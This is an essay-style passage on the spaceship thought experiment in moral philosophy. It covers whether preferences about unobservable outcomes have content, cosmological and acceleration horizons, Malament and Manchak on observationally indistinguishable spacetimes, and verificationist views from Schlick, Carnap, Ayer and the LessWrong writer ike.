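# Moral differences between observationally identical worlds, and the spaceship thought experiment

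## The spaceship case and the question it raises

The spaceship thought experiment in moral philosophy is about preferences for outcomes that the person who holds them can never learn. A ship leaves for a region so remote that no signal from it will ever come back. The woman who sent it wants the people on board to live. Everything she observes for the rest of her life will be the same whether they live or die, so the two possible worlds are *observationally identical* for her. Some philosophers have held views on which her wish has no content. Others think the wish makes sense, and still others grant that there is a fact about whether the passengers live but see no reason for her to care about it.

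### The colony ship

The case comes from *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on rationality and decision theory. The essay is mainly about whether a particle of light still exists once it is beyond everyone's reach. He closes with the spaceship to show why the answer matters. Suppose people are about to launch a ship at nearly the speed of light toward a faraway supercluster, a very large group of galaxies. By the time the travellers have set up a colony there, the expansion of the universe will have accelerated too much for them ever to send a message back. They will have crossed an *event horizon*, a boundary beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer. Yudkowsky asks whether the colony is worth "the purely altruistic effort", for the sake of the happy people who will live there, or whether the reader thinks that the ship "blips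 out of existence" on the way. He adds that this could one day be a very real question.

The word "altruistic" rules out most of the ordinary motives for sending a colony. The people at home will get no trade or news from it. But as one commenter under the essay pointed out, people can affect the colony by what they do now, even though the colony can't affect them later. Funding it makes sense only because the builders can influence how the colonists' lives go, through their choice of fuel, seed stock and hull thickness.

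In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), Yudkowsky used the ship again to argue that a belief with no experimental consequences can still have "important policy consequences", since nobody would send a ship that they expected to vanish before it arrived. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), he wrote that it is true, though not testable, that a ship does not vanish when it crosses the horizon.

In another version, the ship escapes by accelerating forever. This version appears to have no published original as a moral case, but the physics is standard. Greg Egan explains in *The Rindler Horizon* how a ship that accelerates forever stays ahead of any light sent from behind a certain line. Only the crew lose contact, because they can never learn what happened at home after a certain moment, while light from the ship keeps reaching home, later and fainter each time. For the agent to be someone who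 will never know, she therefore has to be on the ship, with the people she loves left behind. A commenter under *Belief in the Implied Invisible* suggested much the same reversal, asking whether a passenger should worry that Earth will blip out of existence during her journey.

### A daughter on board

The more personal version appears in the comments under *The Fabric of Real Things*. A sceptical reader had written that objects too far away ever to interact with do not exist in any meaningful way. Another reader replied with the case of a beloved daughter who wants to join a ship and found a colony beyond her parent's horizon. The parent might be sad never to see her again and proud of her for following a dream, or might think that she will pop out of existence and wonder why she wants to die. The reader claimed that there is a meaningful difference between these two thoughts. The sceptic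 replied that the difference means nothing, because the parent cannot tell whether the daughter died at the boundary, died two days later or lived forever.

The thread then added an offer of money to the case. The daughter leaves tomorrow and will cross the horizon next week. Somebody offers the parent a hundred dollars to inject her with a poison that will lie inactive for a month and then kill her instantly and painlessly. If the daughter were staying at home, the parent would refuse, because her life is worth more than a hundred dollars. If a completely reliable being had promised to kill her next week anyway, the parent would accept, because the poison would never affect her and the parent would gain a hundred dollars. A parent who thinks that crossing the horizon amounts to ceasing to exist should therefore take the money.

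In Yudkowsky's version, a ship that vanished at the horizon would break the laws of physics, so anybody who trusts those laws already has an opinion about which world she is in. With the poison, the passenger could die or survive without breaking any physical law, so the question shifts from what the parent should believe to what she should care about.

One commenter thought that the parent would refuse in either case if she values her daughter's being alive, because the daughter still exists to her own senses. The parent would accept only if she wanted her daughter alive solely for the contact and did not fear what other people would say. The sceptic admitted feeling this reluctance but attributed it to broken intuitions, arguing that poisoning the daughter would make it harder to enjoy imagining her alive. The sceptic also claimed that this outlook has an advantage, because a parent who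 holds it will "fight like hell" to keep the daughter from leaving, whereas the other parent can settle for the idea of her living on somewhere, which the sceptic compared to belief in an afterlife.

### Preferring, believing and caring

A *preference*, in this debate, is a ranking of one state of affairs above another, shown by what a person would give up to get the one she ranks higher. A belief is about which state actually holds. The two were repeatedly confused in the daughter thread. The sceptic objected that it would also be comforting to think of the daughter in heaven, and that nobody should believe something because it would be nice. Another commenter replied that no one had proposed this. The claim was that a person may care about things she will never know about, and then has to estimate how likely they are. That estimate has to come from evidence, and her values explain only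 why she makes it.

People also care about some things for their own sake and others as a means. A parent may want her daughter alive because the daughter's life is good, because she wants letters and visits, or both. Letters and visits stop at the horizon, so only the first reason remains. A commenter in the same thread joked that if things past the horizon stop existing, anyone with a fast ship can annihilate her enemies by flying away from them. The sceptic saw nothing absurd in that, since enemies who can never return are as good as gone. Someone else replied that it depends on whether you want to escape your enemies or punish them. Distance is enough for safety because it prevents contact, but punishment has to happen to the enemies themselves.

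Real answers are often harder to classify. One commenter asked their nine-year-old daughter about a virtual reality machine in which her friends would seem alive while her real friends outside it died. She said she would be fine with that, but only if the machine rewrote her memories to erase any guilt. Her worry about guilt suggests she thought something bad would have happened to her friends, but rewriting her memories would help only her.

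An *unobservable state* is a state of the world that makes no difference to anything a given observer could ever detect. A state is not unobservable merely because it is far away or involves a stranger. A commenter asked the sceptic whether she would pay one dollar for access to a button that would get a rescue team to a stranger being tortured on the other side of the planet. The sceptic said she would, because a chain of causes still connects her to the stranger. She will probably never hear of the stranger again, but it remains possible, whereas in the ship case nothing she did could bring her further news.

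### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the case yields a short argument.

1. After the ship crosses the horizon, no observation open to the agent differs between the passengers' survival and their death.
2. She prefers their survival, and would pay something for it.
3. This preference is not a mistake.
4. So a preference may range over facts that the agent cannot test.
5. So a theory that forbids such preferences is wrong.

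The poison story does not quite meet the stipulation in step 1. A parent who injects her daughter remembers doing it and has an extra hundred dollars, so her later life differs between the two outcomes. This difference let the sceptic explain the refusal by the damage to the parent's imagination. A mechanical fault removes the difference. Suppose that a valve on the ship may fail a month after the crossing, and that the sender can pay beforehand for a better one. Once she has paid, her memories and everything she later experiences are the same whether the valve holds or fails, but she still hopes that it holds.

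Step 2 is a claim about psychology. The case includes a payment to show that she has more than an idle wish, but the payment doesn't show why she wants the valve. She might want to protect the passengers, or she might want to sleep better. One could test this by offering her a cheaper alternative, such as a pill that makes her feel certain the ship is safe. If she only wants peace of mind, she should take the pill and leave the old valve in place.

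The argument depends mostly on step 3. The sceptic rejected that step and also objected that thought experiments "beg the question", because the listener's moral feelings supply the conclusion. This objection is partly right, since a person already convinced that only possible contact matters will find no further reason in the argument to change her mind. But the argument shows that she must also hold that a parent who turns down the hundred dollars for her daughter's sake is confused. Whether she should accept this depends on whether she is more sure of her theory or of the parent's choice, and few theories of meaning or value are as secure as the thought that the parent should not take the money.

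The conclusion is also modest. Step 4 contains the word "may", so a person who feels nothing about travellers out of reach has not contradicted herself. The argument does not settle how much an unseen life should count relative to a seen one, and Step 5 applies only to theories that rule out every preference of this kind.

### Three ways to resist

One could deny that the claim about the ship means anything. If "they are alive out there" has no content, then the sender has nothing to prefer, and step 2 misdescribes her. *Verificationism*, the view that a factual claim has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it, can seem to lead to this denial. A commenter under *Belief in the Implied Invisible* defended a similar view, on which existence is a relation between two or more things, and a photon that can no longer affect Yudkowsky has stopped existing relative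 to him. The commenter called whether it exists relative to anything else undefined and "utterly irrelevant".

A more cautious opponent accepts that claims about the ship are meaningful but denies that the sender has any grounds for believing them. Everything she has ever watched persist was within her reach at the time, so her experience may not be evidence about anything beyond her reach. The sceptic in the daughter thread sometimes argued this way, appealing to David Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying any step from observed cases to unobserved ones. On this view the sender can still have her preference, but she cannot act on it, because if she has no idea whether a better valve helps, she cannot say whether it is worth a cent. Yudkowsky replies that well-tested general laws already cover the ship. This addresses the doubt about evidence, but not the question of why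 the passengers should matter to her.

The sceptic's remaining option is to accept that the passengers are alive and that the sender has good reason to think so, but say that it does not matter. The sceptic also asked why a parent should care whether a daughter is dead or alive if the parent "can't experience her either way". More physics will not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides may agree about every fact. They disagree about value, at step 3.

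The sceptic wrote at different points in one exchange that distant things do not exist in any meaningful sense, that there is no use in deciding whether they do, and that they are not worth caring about. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a claim with no meaning cannot also be true and unimportant. This may be part of why the exchange kept returning to the same points.

### "I cannot check" and "nobody can check"

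The sender cannot check whether the passengers survive, but the passengers observe their own survival as they wake up, eat, quarrel and keep a log. Another example from the comments under *Belief in the Implied Invisible* has the same structure. A black box tortures a person for fifty years and then automatically destroys all the evidence. No outsider will ever find out, though the victim observes the torture the whole time. The commenter still counted the box as a bad thing.

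In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considers the claim that on March 22nd, 2003, the particles in the centre of the Sun arranged themselves into a short-lived chocolate cake. He counts the claim as meaningful and false, although no one will ever be able to test it. The example is a good test for a theory of meaning but a poor one for a theory of value, because the cake would make no one's life better or worse.

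The ship case supports only preferences about what the agent cannot check. Somebody could accept all five steps and still hold that a difference nobody anywhere could detect is not a difference, or does not matter. This distinction also matters for the claim that such preferences are meaningless. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, in a passage reproduced in a University of Notre Dame handout (2011), denied "literal significance" to any statement about a reality beyond "the limits of all possible sense-experience". The happy people in the colony have sense-experience, and if theirs counts, the sender's wish is not meaningless under Ayer's rule. It would be meaningless only if "possible" meant possible for her.

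## When two worlds count as observationally identical

What a person can observe depends on how she moves and how space expands. The horizon results from the ship's acceleration in one version of the thought experiment and from the expansion of the universe in Yudkowsky's.

### The ship that never stops accelerating

Suppose that the ship starts from rest at home and that its crew always feel the same acceleration, *a*. According to LibreTexts' *Event Horizons*, a textbook chapter on relativity, its distance from home at time *t* on home's clocks is, with the speed of light *c* written in,

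x = (c²/a) (√(1 + a²t²/c²) − 1).

As t grows, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, and the ship's path approaches the line x = c(t − c/a). A light ray that leaves home at time c/a follows this line. The ray gains on the ship forever without catching it, and nothing sent later can reach the ship either, because it would have to overtake the ray. At the acceleration of gravity on Earth, c/a is about 0.97 years, or 354 days. The crew can therefore learn what happened at home in the first 354 days after they left, but nothing that happened later.

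The news also arrives more and more slowly. A message sent from home a day before the deadline reaches the ship when the ship's clocks show about 5.7 years, and one sent a second before the deadline arrives when they show nearly 17. A passenger with a perfect telescope would see her family slow almost to a standstill on day 354 and would never see them reach day 355.

Messages from the ship always get home. A letter she sends after five years on board arrives about 168 years after the launch, and one she sends after ten years arrives more than 29,000 years after it. So she can still affect people at home, for example by radioing instructions about her money, but she will never learn the result. Egan calculates when this one-way state begins for a passenger called Eve, whose friend Adam steps off the ship and drifts, which puts him in the same position as somebody who stayed at home. If the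 ship accelerates at Earth gravity, anything Eve sends after about 245 days on board reaches Adam too late for his answer to catch the ship. The ship's signals do reach events behind the horizon, so LibreTexts's statement that these events can never have a causal relationship with the ship is true in only one direction.

The horizon lasts only while the engine runs. By the crew's measurements, the light ray that marks it stays a fixed distance behind them, about one light-year if the ship accelerates at Earth gravity. If they switch off the engine, the ray reaches them about a year later, followed by light from everything that happened at home afterwards. A passenger who never learns what became of her family has, in this sense, chosen not to find out. A real ship would eventually run out of fuel, and the light would then reach her whatever she had chosen.

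### The horizon that no engine removes

Yudkowsky's colonists cannot restore contact by switching anything off. *Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) defines the cosmological event horizon as the distance beyond which light emitted now will never reach us. On its figures, the horizon is now about 16.6 billion light-years away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at 16.5 billion.

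On a map drawn to today's scale, light with infinite time to travel covers only a finite distance, because space keeps growing while the light is on its way. Each year of travel takes it across a smaller fraction of the gap between galaxies. Ord expects lengths eventually to double about every 12 billion years. If they doubled at that rate from today, light would cover half as much distance on that map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, and the total would never exceed about 17 billion light-years. The real figure is slightly lower because space is now growing at a higher percentage rate than it eventually will.

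All this depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate. *The expanding universe* (2017), an introduction to the physics, describes a universe that contains only matter. Light from any distance eventually arrives in such a universe, so it has no event horizon. Ord warns that the accelerating model has strong experimental support but is not settled science. If it is wrong, the colonists' signals may be able to reach home.

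While the expansion keeps accelerating, the isolation is mutual. Ord points out that the farthest place a light signal sent from here now could reach is exactly as far away as the farthest place from which an event happening now could ever affect us. Once the expansion has carried the colony's galaxy past that distance, the colonists and the people at home can no longer reach each other. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light could still get to a galaxy that is now 16 billion light-years away, but the voyage would use up nearly all the distance that light can ever cover from today, and a reply would need the same distance again. Only colonists within about 8.25 billion light-years, half the distance light can ever cover, could report their arrival.

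The sender could follow the ship in one of her own. She would then receive some signals that would never have reached her at home, because an observer's horizon depends on her path. But this would only move her horizon, since every place she could travel to has one too. No ship that leaves home after the colony's galaxy has crossed the horizon there can reach the colony. Once the galaxy is more than twice as far away as that horizon, even a traveller who leaves for it immediately will never receive a signal the colonists send from then on.

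Light that left before the crossing keeps arriving. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light now reaching us from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image from the Hubble Space Telescope, have already crossed. Astronomers still see them as they were billions of years ago and will never see them as they are today. According to *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*, objects approaching the horizon appear to slow down. A sender with a good enough telescope would therefore never see the ship cross. She would see it grow redder, fainter and slower, always a little short of the horizon.

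### Three grades

Two worlds can be observationally identical in a stronger or a weaker sense, depending on whose observations have to match and for how long.

1. They are identical to one observer *so far* if everything she has observed up to now is the same in both.
2. They are identical to one observer *for ever* if nothing that she could ever detect differs between them.
3. They are identical to *every observer anywhere* if nobody, wherever they are, could ever detect a difference.

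Two worlds can be observationally identical so far without being so for ever, as distant galaxies show. By Ord's figures, we can now observe, in principle, the early state of regions that are today up to 46.4 billion light-years away, and that limit will grow towards 62.9 billion. Two worlds that differ only in how a region 55 billion light-years away began are identical to us so far, though our descendants may one day tell them apart. If the region is 70 billion light-years away, they never will. The region itself may be the same in either case. *Concluding Perspective*, an essay on cosmology, asks whether galaxies we can never see are any less real than if they were to come into view in a trillion years.

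For the passenger on the accelerating ship, the world where her family survives and the world where they die are observationally identical only so far, because she can still stop the engine. The case belongs to the second grade only if we add that nobody on board can switch the engine off. The colony ship case belongs there without that addition.

The colony case does not reach the third grade, because the colonists can observe what the sender cannot. This holds even if, in the other world, they all die in their sleep without noticing, because nobody in that world has the survivors' later experiences. The usual candidates for the third grade are stranger, such as a world of philosophical zombies, imagined beings physically and behaviourally identical to people but without conscious experience.

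Whether two worlds reach the third grade can also depend on how we pair their observers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin compared a universe that began 15 billion years ago with one that has exactly the same total history but began within the last four minutes. He called them observationally distinguishable, because things would look very different if the big bang had only just happened. He was comparing the two universes at a fixed date, when the late-starting one contained no observers. *On the mathematics and metaphysics of the hole argument* (2021) replies, "To whom?" The late-starting universe will also contain a Maudlin, about 15 billion years after its beginning, and his experiences will be exactly like those of the actual one. The same is true of everybody else.

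### Malament's definition

Philosophers of physics define observational identity exactly by pairing observers in the two worlds who can see the same things. Malament set out this definition in a 1977 paper, *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times*, building on a proposal by Clark Glymour. A *spacetime* here is the geometry of a universe's entire history, past and future, and each point in it is a place at a time. The *observational past* of a point consists of all the events that could have sent a slower-than-light signal there. Malament assumes ideal observers who only record signals, and signals that carry all the geometrical information available to their senders.

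Glymour calls two spacetimes observationally indistinguishable if every observer in either, even one who lives for ever, has a counterpart in the other whose observational past over her whole life has the same geometry. Malament thought this condition was stricter than necessary, because whether people in universe M can tell that they are not in universe M′ does not depend on what people in M′ can tell. He therefore called M *weakly* observationally indistinguishable from M′ if every point in M has a counterpart in M′ with the same observational past, whether or not every point in M′ has such a counterpart in M.

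His simplest example uses horizons like the cosmological one. It compares two universes, each with a single dimension of space. The first is infinitely long and expands so fast that no observer ever sees more than a certain width of it. The second is a strip of that width with its edges joined, so that space is a closed loop. No observer in either universe, even an immortal one, can find out whether space is infinite or closed. He illustrates the one-way relation by comparing a universe built from two kinds of strip, A and B, with a universe made only of A. An observer in the all-A universe can never rule out B strips beyond her horizon, but an observer who sees a B strip knows that she is not in the all-A universe.

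Malament also separated what an observer can know at a given moment from what she could learn from her complete record. Compare endless flat spacetime with a copy of it that stops at a certain date. No observer in either one can tell at any moment which she is in. But an immortal observer who coasts through the endless one eventually sees more than the truncated copy contains. Malament states in passing that *every* immortal observer in flat spacetime eventually sees all of it. The accelerating ship is a counterexample, because its crew never see day 355 at home. His conclusion that flat spacetime has no counterpart in Glymour's sense still holds, because observers who coast do eventually see all of it.

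These definitions mention only geometry, whereas living and dead colonists differ in how matter behaves. Malament met this objection by also requiring counterparts to agree on the matter and fields in their observational pasts. The two ship worlds still fail his weak condition because it covers every point in a spacetime, and the points at which the colonists eat breakfast have no counterpart in the world where they died. In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, Linford (2026) describes a looser relation, which he calls "super weak". It requires only that some region of one spacetime match a region of the other, so some observers may still be able to tell the two apart. The ship worlds satisfy this relation because the sender's whole life fits inside such a region.

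Two universes can contain different numbers of people even if nobody can tell them apart. If Malament's infinite universe endlessly repeats the contents of the closed one, it contains infinitely many copies of each person, while the closed one contains each person once.

### Manchak's theorem and the replies to it

Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime is weakly indistinguishable from some other, and he sketched an argument. He takes a sequence of points in a spacetime M whose observational pasts together cover M. He then strings copies of those pasts side by side in a new spacetime, M′, as if on a clothesline, and fills the gaps with any geometry that joins up smoothly. Every observer in M then has a counterpart in M′ with the same observational past, and a suitable choice of filler makes M′ a different universe from M.

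Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, turned the sketch into a proof. Because arbitrary filler might break the laws of physics, he used further copies of M instead. He cut slits in each copy, outside any observational past he needed to keep, and joined the copies through the slits into an endless chain. Every small neighbourhood in the chain matches some small neighbourhood in M.

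Manchak proved that for almost any universe there is a different one, obeying all the same local conditions, that nobody in the first could ever rule out. A condition is local if one can check it by looking only at small neighbourhoods, as with Einstein's equation for gravity. The exceptions are spacetimes he calls *causally bizarre*, in which somebody at a single point could observe the whole of spacetime. That can happen only where paths loop back in time. The theorem uses Malament's weak relation, so it covers what any observer knows at any moment of her life, but not the complete record of an immortal. It also guarantees this in only one direction, and some inhabitants of the chain may well be able to tell that they are not in M.

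The counterpart can differ from the original in important ways. Linford reports a 2011 extension by Manchak, in which a universe that looks the same in every direction has a counterpart that does not. Malament had already noticed that if a universe contains a loop in time, some observer will know about it, but no observer in a universe without one will ever be certain of its absence.

Several replies accept the proof but question its importance. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) points out that Manchak's construction puts infinitely many holes into the counterpart spacetime. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) considers dismissing such patchwork universes as unphysical. Linford agrees that the chains are implausible, but answers that the theorem requires only that some counterpart exist and that there are many other ways to build one, including much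 less "monstrous" examples by Gordon Belot (2023). Each counterpart may be improbable even if the collection as a whole is not, but this leaves open how probable the collection is.

Linford also responds to the objection that we can infer the unseen parts of the universe from the seen ones. He argues that such inferences rest on laws of nature, and that nearly all known laws are local. Manchak's counterpart satisfies the same local laws as the original, so evidence for the laws supports both equally. Linford compares this with a radioactive nucleus: once we know its chance of decaying in the next second, no further facts about the past will help us predict whether it does. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that simpler universes are more probable to begin with, because she has a reason to favour the original that does not come from the laws.

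Linford himself is interested in whether the universe had a beginning. He argues that nobody could establish this by observation, since a universe in which every past is finite has a counterpart in which some pasts are infinite. His general proof does not guarantee that the counterpart obeys the same local laws, so he constructs two counterparts for simple expanding universes filled with dust, both of which satisfy Einstein's equation. One of them contains an infinitely thin shell of matter, which he defends as the kind of idealization astrophysicists routinely accept.

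The sender can believe that the colonists are alive without knowing the overall shape of the universe. She needs the ship to fly through ordinary space that obeys ordinary laws, and Manchak's counterparts obey those laws in every small region. But she cannot rule out by observation that space beyond her horizon connects to another region, perhaps through one of Manchak's slits, and that something from there could harm the colonists.

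## The verificationist case that such preferences have no content

The sender's hope would have no content if the words "the passengers are alive" became meaningless once the ship was out of her reach. Yudkowsky wrote in *No Logical Positivist I* that verificationism has this result, because no experiment could distinguish the ship's survival from its disappearance. He was criticizing logical positivism, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s. Fieser (2008), in *Logical Positivism*, traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's early argument that statements in metaphysics and ethics are meaningless because they have no connection with facts. The leading positivists would probably have agreed with Yudkowsky about the ship, though.

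### The mountain and the electron

Moritz Schlick led the Vienna Circle, the group at the centre of the movement. He published "Positivism and Realism" in 1932 in reply to a lecture by the physicist Max Planck defending realism, the view that things exist independently of anyone's experience of them. Shaffer notes in *Introduction*, the preface to a volume containing both texts, that far more people have read the reply than the lecture, largely because Ayer reprinted the reply in his 1959 anthology, *Logical Positivism*.

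According to Schlick, a person understands a question when she can state the conditions under which the answer would be yes and those under which it would be no. Definitions explain words with more words, so eventually someone has to point to something in experience. Schlick concludes that to say what a sentence means is to say what experiences would make it true. If every experience would be the same whether a sentence is true or false, the sentence "communicates nothing".

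Schlick gives the example of someone who claims that every electron contains a nucleus that is always present but never has any effects outside the electron. He would ask what would change if the nucleus were not there, and the only possible answer is that nothing would change. He concludes that the speaker has failed to tell anyone anything, not that the claim is false.

By contrast, Schlick has no doubt that it makes sense to say there is a mountain 3,000 metres high on the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen in 1932. He thinks it would make just as much sense if science had shown that no human being would ever reach it. He calls such a claim *verifiable in principle*, because we can describe, without contradicting ourselves, the experiences that would settle it, whether or not anyone can ever have them. Nobody can do this for the nucleus, because the speaker has stipulated that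 no experience would bear on it. Schlick insists that the two cases differ in kind, since verifying the claim about the mountain might be extremely difficult, but verifying the claim about the nucleus would involve a contradiction.

The colony is like the mountain, because the sender can say what she would find if she were on board: people eating breakfast, a log with recent entries, and a valve that holds. The expansion of space prevents her from going, but Schlick ignores physical obstacles. He also would not have thought that the ship stops existing, since he called it absurd for a philosophy to imply that the chair by the wall ceases to exist whenever he turns his back.

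A critic might find this test too generous and require an observation that the laws of physics allow. The colonists make such an observation every morning, so the critic has to require one that the sender herself can still make. This requirement has an odd result. While the ship is within range, "the valve will hold" means something, because she could go after the ship and look. Once the ship passes out of range, the sentence stops meaning anything, although nothing has happened to the valve and she notices no change.

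The spaceship thought experiment is a good objection to this one-observer version of verificationism, but Schlick did not hold that version. He warned that a philosopher who thinks he can speak only of what is given to himself is a solipsist, someone who believes that nothing exists but his own mind. Schlick regarded solipsism as metaphysics too.

Schlick wrote that if sentences had some further meaning that nobody could verify, it would make no difference to our ethical attitudes, because any difference would be a way of verifying it. But a difference in attitudes need not verify anything. A man who believes in the hidden nucleus might pay a priest to bless it. We could observe the payment, but he would pay whether or not the nucleus was there, so the payment would be evidence about him and not about electrons. Schlick could answer that the man is responding only to a form of words. But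 if people can do that, then what they will pay for does not show that their words mean anything, and the sender's cheque for the better valve supports neither side.

### Carnap's list

Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, gave what may be the best reason for wanting a rule of this kind. In *The Meaning Criterion*, part of his *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), he lists expressions that seem less and less meaningful. The first is "Jupiter sits in this cloud", where nothing about the cloud or anything else could reveal the god's presence. Then come "This rock is sad", "This triangle is virtuous", "Berlin horse blue" and, near the end, "bu ba bi", which everyone agrees is noise. Anyone who thinks the sentence about Jupiter means something has to say where in the list meaning stops, and Carnap doubts that anyone can do this without being arbitrary. The same difficulty arises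 for preferences. If a woman offered a hundred dollars to have a triangle be virtuous, we would not know what she wanted, however sincere she was.

Carnap then sorts statements by their connection with experience. An experience *supports* a statement if the statement describes it, or if we can infer the statement from it together with earlier experiences. A statement is *testable* if we can say how to get an experience that would support it or its denial. "In the next room is a three-legged table" is testable because we can go and look. A statement has *factual content* if we can at least conceive of such an experience and describe it. "There is a certain red colour whose sight causes terror" has factual content because anyone can imagine seeing such a red and being terrified, but it is not testable because nobody knows where to find that red.

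Carnap requires only that a statement have factual content, a standard he claims is as liberal as any that the most liberal physicist or historian would use. He adds that a statement is still meaningful if earlier experience supported it but nobody can test it any longer, though we should have less confidence in it. For the sender, "The valve was sound at launch" is such a statement. "The valve held in its second month" has only factual content, which is enough to make it meaningful by Carnap's standard.

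Carnap imagines two geographers who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain is a legend. One is a realist, and the other is an idealist who thinks that only minds and their perceptions are real. They agree about the mountain's position, shape and height, but the realist adds that the mountain is also real, and the idealist that only their perceptions of it are. Neither proposes an experiment to settle this disagreement, and Carnap holds that the added claims have no content. By this standard, the sender's hope that the colonists are alive has content, but she adds nothing to it by hoping that the world they live in is also real.

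### Ayer on facts and attitudes

Ayer brought these ideas to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He reused Schlick's example of the lunar mountain, and he required only that some possible observation be relevant to a statement's truth, not that it prove the statement. Carnap relaxed his own standard at about the same time. In *Testability and Meaning*, he pointed out that a sentence implies endless predictions, so nobody ever finishes verifying it, and the most we can get is "gradually increasing confirmation".

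Ayer also had a theory of ethics, *emotivism*. He argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only the fact that the other person stole the money. The word "wrongly" acts like a tone of horror or an exclamation mark. It expresses disapproval, and an expression of disapproval is neither true nor false. The speaker is not reporting that he disapproves, which would be stating a fact about himself.

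An emotivist therefore cannot tell the sender that her preference is false. In the earlier argument, Ayer could grant that her preference is not a mistake, but only because he thinks no preference could be one. If he objects, he has to object to what she prefers. A hope consists of an attitude and the thing hoped for, and "the colonists live" is an ordinary factual statement that can pass or fail a criterion of meaning. If it failed, she would be like somebody who hopes that bu ba bi. It passes Ayer's own test, so he cannot object to the content of her hope, and all he can say about the attitude is whether he shares it.

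### A stricter version

The pseudonymous writer ike defends a version that does threaten the spaceship thought experiment in *This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. The post holds that a belief about the outside world is meaningless if it does not change what the believer expects to experience, though it exempts mathematics. It begins with an imagined world that has no causal contact with ours. Somebody describes that world's physics and history, then adds that it "really exists". When ike asked several people what the addition meant, nobody could explain it without using equally vague words. The post then applies the same reasoning to our own world. We have a model, or map, that predicts our experiences, and adding that the map describes something real changes none of the predictions.

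ike holds that the map is for making predictions. It may well contain the ship after the ship crosses the horizon, but ike sees no reason to care about parts of the map that yield no predictions. Yudkowsky's replies to people who think that distant things disappear therefore do not apply to ike, who does not claim that they disappear and denies that there is a question about whether they do.

Altruism gave ike more trouble, because it is unclear in what sense benefiting other people can be good if their existence is meaningless. The author calls this a tough question, suspects that everything "adds up to normality", and offers two replies. The first is that distance is irrelevant. For ike, asking whether the man next door has inner experiences is as incoherent as asking whether the colonists do, so if kindness to neighbours still makes sense, kindness to colonists should too. The second is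 that realists have no great argument for altruism either. One reader agreed with most of the post and said that only the ship and other people's inner lives still bothered them.

In the comments, another reader objected that altruism is a value, not a belief. ike replied more bluntly this time, calling altruism an incoherent preference "because it refers to entities that are meaningless". A person can coherently want a unicorn even though she will never get one, but she cannot coherently want both to have a unicorn and not to have one. ike considered altruism incoherent too, and held that nobody could build a mind that pursued an incoherent goal. The reader then pointed out that one's own past and future selves seem to be meaningless by the same argument, which would make selfish plans incoherent as well. ike answered that claims about future experiences are still coherent, so a person can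 have preferences about them.

It is hard to maintain both that everything adds up to normality and that the sender's preference is incoherent, because the first implies that she buys the valve and the second leaves her no reason to. The comparison with the neighbour does not help much, because ike's theory can replace kindness to a neighbour with a preference about one's own experiences. A woman who feeds her neighbour can expect to see him eat and hear him thank her, and she may prefer those experiences to the ones she would have if he starved. The sender can have no such preference in the colonists' case, since her experiences are the same whatever happens to them.

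The two cases match only in what she wants for the neighbour's own sake, which is that he not be hungry, regardless of what she sees. But then the comparison also works against the verificationist. Most people are more confident that they can want this for a neighbour than they are of any theory of existence, and if they can want it for him, they can want it for the colonists.

### The argument from the multiverse

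In September 2020 ike followed up with *The Short Case for Verificationism*, which argues for verificationism directly. The argument relies on the level IV multiverse, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible world exists. An *ontological claim* is a claim that something exists or is real.

1. The level IV multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
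3. So we cannot know that we are not in it.
4. If we are in it, ontological claims about our world are meaningless, because we exist at once in worlds where they are true and in worlds where they are not.
5. So if we can know that ontological claims are meaningful, we can know that we are not in it.
6. So we cannot know that ontological claims about our world are meaningful.

The premises use words that ike regards as meaningless. The argument is meant to force a realist to either accept the conclusion or admit that some premise has no meaning, and ike is content with either.

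A realist can also deny step 2, which sets a very high standard for knowledge. The sender might be dreaming, but few people infer from this that she cannot know she has hands. When a reader asked why an improbable possibility should matter so much, ike answered only that the argument does not depend on probability.

Another reader noticed that step 4 needs a theory of personal identity on which someone with many copies is all of them at once. If each copy is a separate person, a claim about "our world" can be true when one copy makes it and false when another does, just as "it is raining here" can be true in one town and false in the next. According to ike, every universe we can't rule out being in contains a copy of us, but this does not show that the copies are one person.

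The conclusion is also weaker than the title suggests. The reader who questioned step 4 observed that the argument shows at most that we cannot know verificationism is false, and did not see this as a problem. The sender could not be certain that her hope has content, but she might still buy the valve in case it does.

### Does the principle pass its own test?

Verificationism itself is hard to confirm or refute by observation. Schlick replied that he was describing what must be in place before anyone can state a theory, not proposing a theory himself. In his second edition of 1946, Ayer treated the principle as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. ike calls it an account of meaning and applies it only to claims about what exists, a restriction one commenter considered a dodge.

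Calling the principle a definition saves it from contradiction, but nobody has to adopt a definition. Replying to commenters, ike said that definitions are neither true nor false and can only match what people mean more or less well, and predicted that most people, if polled, would say that a value has to be coherent. They probably would, but most would also say that they understand the hope that the colonists live. A definition that has to match what people mean must account for that too.

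### Church and Quine

The logician Alonzo Church found a different fault. In 1936 Ayer had counted a statement as factual if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises do not entail alone. Every statement passes this test, because any sentence S, together with the premise "if S, then this is white", entails "this is white", which the premise alone does not entail.

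In 1946 Ayer tightened the rule. A statement is *directly* verifiable if it reports an observation, or if, combined with observation reports, it entails a further observation report that those reports do not entail alone. It is *indirectly* verifiable if, combined with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of these premises must be true by definition or already shown to be directly or indirectly verifiable.

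Church, in a review of 1949, took three observation reports, O₁, O₂ and O₃, none of which entails another, and any sentence S at all, such as the one about the electron's nucleus. He then built the sentence

D: (not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S).

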